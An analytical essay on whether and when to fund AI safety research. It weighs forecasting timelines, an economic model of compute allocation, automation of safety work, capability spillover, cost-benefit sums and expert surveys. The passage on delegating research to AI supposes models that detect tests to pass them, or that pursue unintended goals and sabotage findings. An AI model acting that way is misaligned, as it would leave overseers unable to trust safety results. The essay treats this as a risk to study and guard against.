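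With a median of four years, a programme that starts today has a 50% chance of success. Waiting two years to start lowers that chance to 35.4%, a drop of 14.6 percentage points.

| Median arrival | Four-year programme, start now | Four-year programme, start in two years | Loss | Loss for a one-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.3% | 1.6% | 4.7 points | 37.5 points |
| 2 years | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5 points | 35.4 points |
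| 4 years | 50.0% | 35.4% | 14.6 points | 24.6 points |
| 8 years | 70.7% | 59.5% | 11.3 points | 14.6 points |
| 30 years | 91.2% | 87.1% | 4.1 points | 4.4 points |

The four-year programme loses most from delay when the median forecast for AI's arrival is about 3.4 years away, and loses less as the median gets shorter. If AI is a year away, the programme will almost certainly finish too late whenever it starts. The one-year project loses most from delay when arrival is closest. Very short forecasts are therefore a reason to choose shorter projects rather than to rush into a four-year programme. Lifland and colleagues themselves call mainly for a pause or a much slower pace of development, which would make longer projects useful again.

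Waiting two years loses the four-year programme 13 points using Metaculus' median, which is about six years away, and 5 or 6 points using the Forecasting Research Institute's medians. Even the smaller loss could matter if the harm were very large, but a funder with a good alternative use for the money might accept it.

The constant rate keeps the arithmetic simple but is probably wrong, since most forecasters expect the risk of arrival to rise over time. If everyone knew that dangerous AI would arrive in exactly five years, the four-year programme could start up to a year late and still finish in time, but if it started two years late it would finish too late to help.

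Whatever the forecast, waiting helps the programme only if it finishes earlier as a result. After a two-year delay, better models to study and clearer problems would have to cut the work from four years to less than two. That is possible for research on behaviour that no current model shows. It is much less likely for research on misuse, because models that can attack computer networks already exist.

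### Li Gan's model of spending on safety early

A programme is also useful before it ends if its early findings protect later models. Gan (2026) builds an economic model around this idea in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the model, a single AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers while its AI advances from automating all the company's coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this advance takes 18 months, and the company allocates 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

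The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its chance per month, given that it hasn't happened yet, is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>

The first term, *h*, is the hazard from a model of a given capability for as long as it is in use. The second, *k*, is the hazard from each further step in capability. Both depend on how capable the AI is. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and increasing it by ln 2 (about 0.69) halves every later hazard. If the hazards over the whole period add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>.

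Safety knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety's share ÷ 5%))

In Gan's formula, half of the usual learning happens without dedicated compute, for example from watching models in use, and the rest has diminishing returns. Halving the hazard takes eight months when 5% of the company's compute goes to safety and 2.9 months when all of it does, so twenty times the share makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. The formula expresses the idea that research takes serial time, but Gan assumed its numbers or fitted them to other people's judgements.

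Gan then asks how far extra safety research could lower the risk if customers gave up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. In this scenario, capability research continues as before, so no milestone is delayed.

| Plan | Safety's share of compute | Modelled risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| Constant extra safety | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
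| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Customers give up the same amount under each of the last three plans, so moving the safety work earlier lowers the risk by 6.7 points without taking more from them. The work is only relatively early, because the two-stage plan keeps the higher share for about 12 of the 18 months. The AI improves slowly at first and very fast at the end, and three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in roughly the last three months.

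Early spending is better for two main reasons. First, knowledge gained earlier protects more of the 18-month period. Second, taking compute from customers sacrifices less value early, when the company has less compute and its models are worse. The second reason assumes that safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. If part of the learning grew with the amount, this advantage would shrink or disappear.

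If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to 14%. The plan removes about 49% of the cumulative hazard, *H*, in both cases, so a reader who finds 75% far too high can still accept the argument about timing.

None of these percentages is a measurement. The 75% and the 18 months come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, a target adapted from the same example, and states that the numbers "are not estimates". Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well, and the model calculates what follows. If it didn't work, the extra compute would deprive customers of their services and leave the risk at 75%. Gan says in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured how much a month of safety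 research reduces this kind of risk.

Even on these favourable assumptions, the twelve-stage plan leaves a 51% risk of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the model to three competing companies. If all three had to devote 25% of their compute to safety while they raced, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. If they instead agreed on a slower pace, development would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. The last figure is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, but within this scenario, increasing safety research reduces the risk much less than slowing development does.

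### Leaving the work to AI

The strongest reason to wait is that AI may soon do safety research much faster than people can. Suppose AI that can do this arrives in two years. A four-year programme that starts now will be half finished by then. If AI does the rest 50 times faster, the programme will end about two weeks later. A programme that hadn't started would take AI about four weeks, so two years of human work would bring the end forward by only about two weeks.

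That calculation assumes that AI speeds up every part of the research, including checking it. If people have to do the checking, and it makes up half the work, the earlier bottleneck formula implies that the research can go at most twice as fast. The programme that started now would finish one year after the AI researchers arrive, and the one that waited would finish two years after. Whether early human work is nearly worthless or saves a year depends on how much of the checking people can safely hand over to AI.

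Safety research is hard to delegate to AI because its results can be hard to check. When an AI proposes a better training method, people can run it and see whether the new model's error falls. When it proposes a way to stop models from deceiving their users, a good test result may mean either that the method works or that the model has detected the test. If AI systems produce 1,000 findings, 5% are wrong, and reviewers catch four-fifths of the wrong ones, ten wrong findings remain. A company could tolerate ten bad ideas for a faster chatbot, but one wrong finding about whether a model is under control could cause the harm that the research was meant to prevent. The danger is greater if the AI systems doing the research have goals that their developers didn't intend, because their mistakes would then not be random.

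Current AI systems can help researchers but probably can't replace them, because they are still weak at work that needs judgement, such as choosing goals. Gan's use of Claude is a fair example of what AI can contribute now: Claude derived the algebra and wrote the simulations, and Gan checked the output. Researchers who start today already get this help, which is a reason not to wait.

AIs that can do safety research also have to arrive before the danger does. An AI that can do all safety research can probably do all capability research too, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. In Gan's scenario, waiting for AI to automate coding would leave about 15 months before the worst of the danger. A research programme that would take people four years would then have to run at least 3.2 times as fast, which is more than the twofold speed-up in the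 example where people do half the work. A company would also have to assign enough of its AI researchers to safety. Relying on that is risky, given that OpenAI broke its promise of computing power for its Superalignment team.

The model of early spending depends on the same question. Gan assumes that better AI makes capability research ten times as productive over the 18 months but doesn't make safety research any more productive. Spending could shift later only if safety research's productivity also rose, by more than 3.2-fold over the period and fast enough to outweigh the danger in the meantime.

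Some human research would stay valuable even if AI did nearly all the rest. Methods for checking AI's work, detecting sabotage, and limiting what an untrusted system can do have to exist before anyone hands research over to AI. Advocates who expect research to be automated soon therefore have reason to fund that work now and leave problems with easily checked answers to AI.

### When safety research brings the danger closer

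The calculations so far leave out a drawback of early safety work, which is that it can also advance capabilities. This effect is called capability spillover. Training a model to follow instructions may make it safer, but it also makes it more useful, which attracts customers and money for the next model. A better understanding of how a model works could likewise help someone build a stronger one.

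Under the constant-rate assumption, the chance of finishing in time depends only on the ratio of the years of safety research remaining to the median years until dangerous AI. If both are four years, the chance is 50%. A finding that shortens the median to 3.5 years lowers the chance to 45%, unless it also saves half a year of safety work, which keeps the chance at 50%. Spillover is therefore worth accepting when a project shortens the remaining safety work by a larger percentage than it shortens the median time until dangerous AI.

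Both percentages are hard to estimate, and the second depends on what other people would have done. If capability researchers would have made the same discovery a month later, the spillover speeds up capabilities by at most a month. Keeping a finding private could reduce that speedup, but other safety researchers then couldn't use or check the finding.

Gan finds that uncertainty about spillover hinders planning more than uncertainty about how productive safety research is. The paper tests 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten without spillover, a regulator who had to fix the division of compute in advance ended up within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest risk available to one who knew which version was true. In the three with spillover, the gap reached 5.9 points, because spillover offsets some of the delay and lost services that the policy causes, and a regulator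 who knew about it could have assigned more compute to safety research. The result covers only a small set of simple policies, and none of the 13 versions assumes that safety research is very unproductive.

Safety projects differ widely in how much they are likely to advance AI capabilities. Alignment training often improves the product directly. Monitoring and control mostly serve to catch or contain an existing model, and are less likely to make the next one more capable. A funder who worries that safety research could hasten dangerous AI can start with monitoring and control.

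## Weighing the trends and the objections together

A monitoring project can start in time, avoid helping capability research and still be a poor use of money. To judge whether the money would be well spent, a funder has to combine the evidence about growth, risk and neglect to estimate what the project would achieve, and can easily count the same evidence twice.

### One development measured three ways

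Training compute, the Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons all track one development, though advocates often list them as three reasons to expect dangerous AI soon. Compute is one cause of higher scores, and the index and time horizons both come from testing the same frontier models, largely on tasks that a computer can grade. Naam's rule of thumb converts between the index and time horizons.

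Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 that dangerous AI will arrive within ten years, and thinks each of the three trends is three times as likely to appear if that is true as if it is false. If the trends are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27, which raises the probability from 20% to 87%. If the second and third trends add nothing to the first, the odds only triple and the probability is 43%. The right answer is somewhere between, because the measures share some sources of error but not all. For example, a flaw in how testers mark tasks would inflate both the index and the horizons, but not the count of chips.

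Evidence about what models do, such as the break-in at Hugging Face and AISI's simulated attacks, adds more to the case than another growth curve would, because it bears directly on the premise that risks grow with capability. Expert opinion is not fully independent of the trends, because the experts have seen the same charts.

### A break-even sum

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. Let *p* be the chance that it happens, and *r* the share of that chance that an extra $1 billion of safety research would remove. The research is worth its cost when

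*p* × *r* × $100 trillion > $1 billion

or, dividing both sides by $100 trillion, when *p* × *r* is more than 1 in 100,000.

| Chance of catastrophe, *p* | Share removed, *r* | Return on each dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | $100 |
| 1% | 1% | $10 |
| 1% | 0.1% | $1 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 cents |
| 10% | 0.001% | 10 cents |

The trends are evidence about *p*. If someone raises *p* from 1% to 2% because of faster progress, the return doubles. But the trends provide almost no information about *r*, which depends on whether the problems have solutions, whether developers would adopt them, and what other researchers would have found anyway. Faster progress may lower *r* by leaving less time to finish the work. Because *r* measures the effect of the next billion dollars, it also falls as the field grows and returns diminish.

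An uncertain *r* still counts in the calculation. Someone who sees a 10% chance that *r* is 1% and a 90% chance that it is zero has an average *r* of 0.1%. If *p* is 1%, spending the billion exactly breaks even, and all of the expected benefit comes from the 10% chance that the research works.

The probability also has to describe the same event as the loss. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. But their examples of a catastrophe included a loss of $100 billion, a thousandth of the loss in the calculation above. With a 10% chance of a loss that size, $1 billion of research would have to remove a tenth of the risk to break even. Readers also can't simply combine the 24 probabilities, because a single cyberattack could count under several of the risks.

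The same experts thought that practical mitigations would leave only five of the risks above 10%. Judgements of how much of the danger people could remove are rare, but this one covers mitigation in general, so it doesn't give a value of *r* for research.

### Charles Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the value that US agencies put on a life when they set safety rules, about $10 million, instead of assuming a loss of $100 trillion. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations. He cites Covid-19 as a precedent, since the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

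In his model, spending *x* leaves a risk of

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−α*x*</sup>

Here δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk without any spending, φ is the part that spending can remove, and α describes how effective the spending is. Jones's baseline is a one-time risk of 1% after ten years. Spending can remove up to half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly when the risk was low and spending was ineffective.

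The recommended spending looks too high given Jones's own inputs. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 version of the model appears to mix units, because the value of life is expressed in single years of income and the spending in ten-year periods.

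Jones's value of life is still a useful benchmark. Removing a 1% risk to 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion, so spending $1 billion would pay for itself if it removed 0.003% of that risk. On Jones's baseline assumptions, it would remove about 0.001%, which is too little to cover the cost. If it removed 1% of the risk, as in the second row of the table above, it would return more than 300 times its cost. Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth. Jones's assumption may be too pessimistic for a small field because it is based on an enormous hypothetical programme, whereas the first few billion dollars could go to the best projects.

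### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times about the future of AI. One question is whether society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does now.

| When asked | Respondents | Want "more" or "much more" priority | 50% date for machines better and cheaper at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 70% | 2047 |
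| December 2024 | 1,580 | 72% | 2042 |

The numbers of respondents come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page on the newest edition, published in September 2026. The first two levels of support come from *2022 ai expert survey results*, the third from DailyAI and the last from Portfolio.

Shorter forecasts don't seem to be the main reason researchers want more safety work. Support rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, while the expected date moved by only two years. Support then rose by three points while the date moved 17 years closer. Most of the increase may have come before 2022, since *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68% support in a separate survey, though that survey defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy.

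The question also didn't ask respondents to weigh safety research against other priorities. A respondent could want more safety research and more medical AI, so the 72% supports giving safety more resources but doesn't show that it should come first. Opinions on speed were much more evenly divided. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35% wanted more safety research without wanting a slowdown.

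For the latest edition of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, compared with 15% in 2023, and removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. If supporters of more safety research were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 56%. Support would fall below half only if they were more than about 2.6 times as likely to reply.

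AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some reasons to doubt a bias that large. The invitations didn't mention risk, respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. People who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar outcome, 5%, as the whole group. This last comparison, however, addresses a related question and comes from the previous edition of the survey.

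In the newest edition, the median for such an outcome doubled to 10%. The question covers permanent, severe loss of human power as well as extinction, so it isn't a forecast that everyone will die. At 10%, $1 billion would need to remove only 0.01% of the risk to break even, but AI Impacts describes such answers as rough estimates. The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% among the audience for a Harvard event, who answered an adapted version of the question beforehand.

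The answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they predate all the incidents of 2026. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts draws on. Newer evidence is limited. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026, almost 40% of 103 researchers wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. That doesn't show a rise from 34%, because the margin of error is near ten points and the question was different.

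### Present harms and unlikely catastrophes

Advocates for people whom AI already harms have a good claim on the same money. The sepsis tool that failed in hospitals had identifiable victims, and someone who audits such tools can show within months what she prevented, while someone who works on loss of control may never know whether her work mattered. Most AI researchers also don't see extinction as their main worry. In another survey, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest concern about AI, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. More named control or alignment, and far more named the ways people use AI after its release. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping to spread false information, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals.

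How common a worry is doesn't determine what additional funding would achieve. The two agendas also overlap. Around 70% of the AI Impacts respondents were seriously concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that weapons and cyberattacks were also the most common choice among the 272 experts' top three concerns. Safety research includes work on both.

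Where the agendas compete, the choice between them should depend on their returns. If a programme of audits reliably saves $5 for every dollar spent, safety research has a higher return when *p* and *r* are both 1%, but a lower one if *r* is only 0.3%. An advocate who can't defend an estimate of *r* therefore can't show that safety research should displace the audits. The case for taking the money from capability research is easier to make, because that would leave the audits' funding intact.

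A related complaint is that multiplying a small probability by a huge loss can justify almost anything. Anyone who claimed a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a $100 trillion loss could ask for $1 billion, and nobody could prove that the true chance was 1 in 10 million. There is evidence that *p* is not tiny. Half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put it at 10% or more, and an earlier forecasting tournament produced an estimate near 3% for extinction from AI this century. This answers only a little of the complaint, because even when *p* and *r* are both 1%, the $1 billion has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of averting the catastrophe.

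Governments spend money on risks that small when the potential loss of life is large, and with the value of life Jones uses, the argument doesn't need trillions of future people. The better protection against being fooled is to fund work that shows results along the way. A funder can find out within a year whether a monitoring system catches agents that exceed their instructions, and stop paying if it doesn't. That result gives some evidence about *r*, which the size of the potential loss can't provide.

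### Whether research is the right tool

Some safety research can't succeed until the systems it concerns exist. A method for controlling an AI that outthinks its developers may fail for reasons that tests on present models could not reveal, and money spent on it now could produce theories that nobody can test. This lowers *r* for the most speculative projects. The objection hardly applies to research on containing agents or stopping misuse, which can use existing models.

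Someone can accept that research would work and still think slower development would do more. Gan's scenario with three competing companies supports that view, because agreeing to slow down reduced the modelled risk far more than extra safety compute did. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, goes further. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he thinks companies overstate the coordination problem they face and could simply stop on their own.

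Slowing down also delays AI's benefits, and the harm from that depends on what the benefits would have been. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. People with one standard attitude to risk would accept a chance of up to 33%. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, because extra consumption matters less to them than extra years of life. But if the AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even cautious people would accept about 25%. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will therefore see delay as far more harmful than someone who expects it only to raise consumption.

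Research and slower development can also support each other. A pause without safety research leaves much of the problem for later, and regulators need good tests to decide when a pause should end. Gan treats both as part of one decision about where extra safety compute should come from. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also lengthens exposure to each generation of models and postpones the benefits of the finished AI.

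In Gan's baseline, it is better to take compute for safety research from capability research than from customers if customers would receive less than 63.5% of the company's compute once development ended. The better source also depends on how much compute research already uses. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With a research share that high, in the model, it is better to take the compute from capability research even if customers could use everything freed by ending development. These results depend on the model's assumption that safety research works well, but they show that increasing the safety budget and slowing frontier development can be compatible.

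### The companies' interest in the story

AI companies may have financial reasons to warn about AI's dangers. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors, and strict rules can burden small companies more than large ones. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind raises this suspicion about herself in a recorded interview, pointing out that an AI company pays her. Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research also comes from Anthropic, which decides what outsiders may see.

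Some of the people giving warnings have left their companies. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior staff often softened their language for the press. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Resigning is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. People who speak out are also a selected group. The organisation that recorded Phuong's interview found its subjects through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented.

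Campaigners also have interests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of AI leadership. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

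The simplest response is to set all of this testimony aside. AISI's hacking tests, the laboratory trial with novices and the AI Impacts surveys would remain as evidence, but the claim that AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress would be much weaker. A sceptic about the companies should therefore lower their estimate of urgency more than their estimate of risk.

### Pacing the frontier or preparing to

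Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Gan adds that Amodei wanted companies to spend the time gained on safety research. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Ten years earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei had asked only for more research on accidents.

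*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies, asks governments to pace development. Unlike a single company, a government can bind every competitor in its territory, though it can also keep a bad rule for years.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, accept much of the letter's evidence without endorsing its conclusion. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues agree that the data show rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much such automation would speed up capabilities or whether it would cause severe harm, and they haven't decided whether pacing would do more good than harm. They also worry that a public backlash could produce crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

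They therefore recommend measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never came. Companies would publish more about how far they have automated their research, and Congress would require them to report on the risks of models they use internally. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They also recommend work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other, and research on making society more resilient. If pacing became necessary, the government would first define a threshold for dangerous automation. Companies that crossed it would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

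People who agree on the trends can still disagree about pacing if they differ on how likely automated research is to be dangerous. Suppose preparation costs $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the research turned out to be dangerous. Preparation is worth its cost if the chance of danger is above 1%. Suppose a slowdown costs $500 billion in delayed benefits and would prevent $10 trillion of harm in the same case. It is worth its cost only if the chance is above 5%. Someone who puts the chance at 3% should prepare but not slow down, while someone who puts it at 10% should do both.

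Fist and Khan's approach is weakest if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, because Congress could still be debating the reporting rules when a company crossed the threshold. Their plan also needs a threshold that outsiders can measure. The best current estimate of how much AI is speeding up a company's research depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Developing a public measure would therefore be useful safety research, even for people who think pacing will never be necessary.
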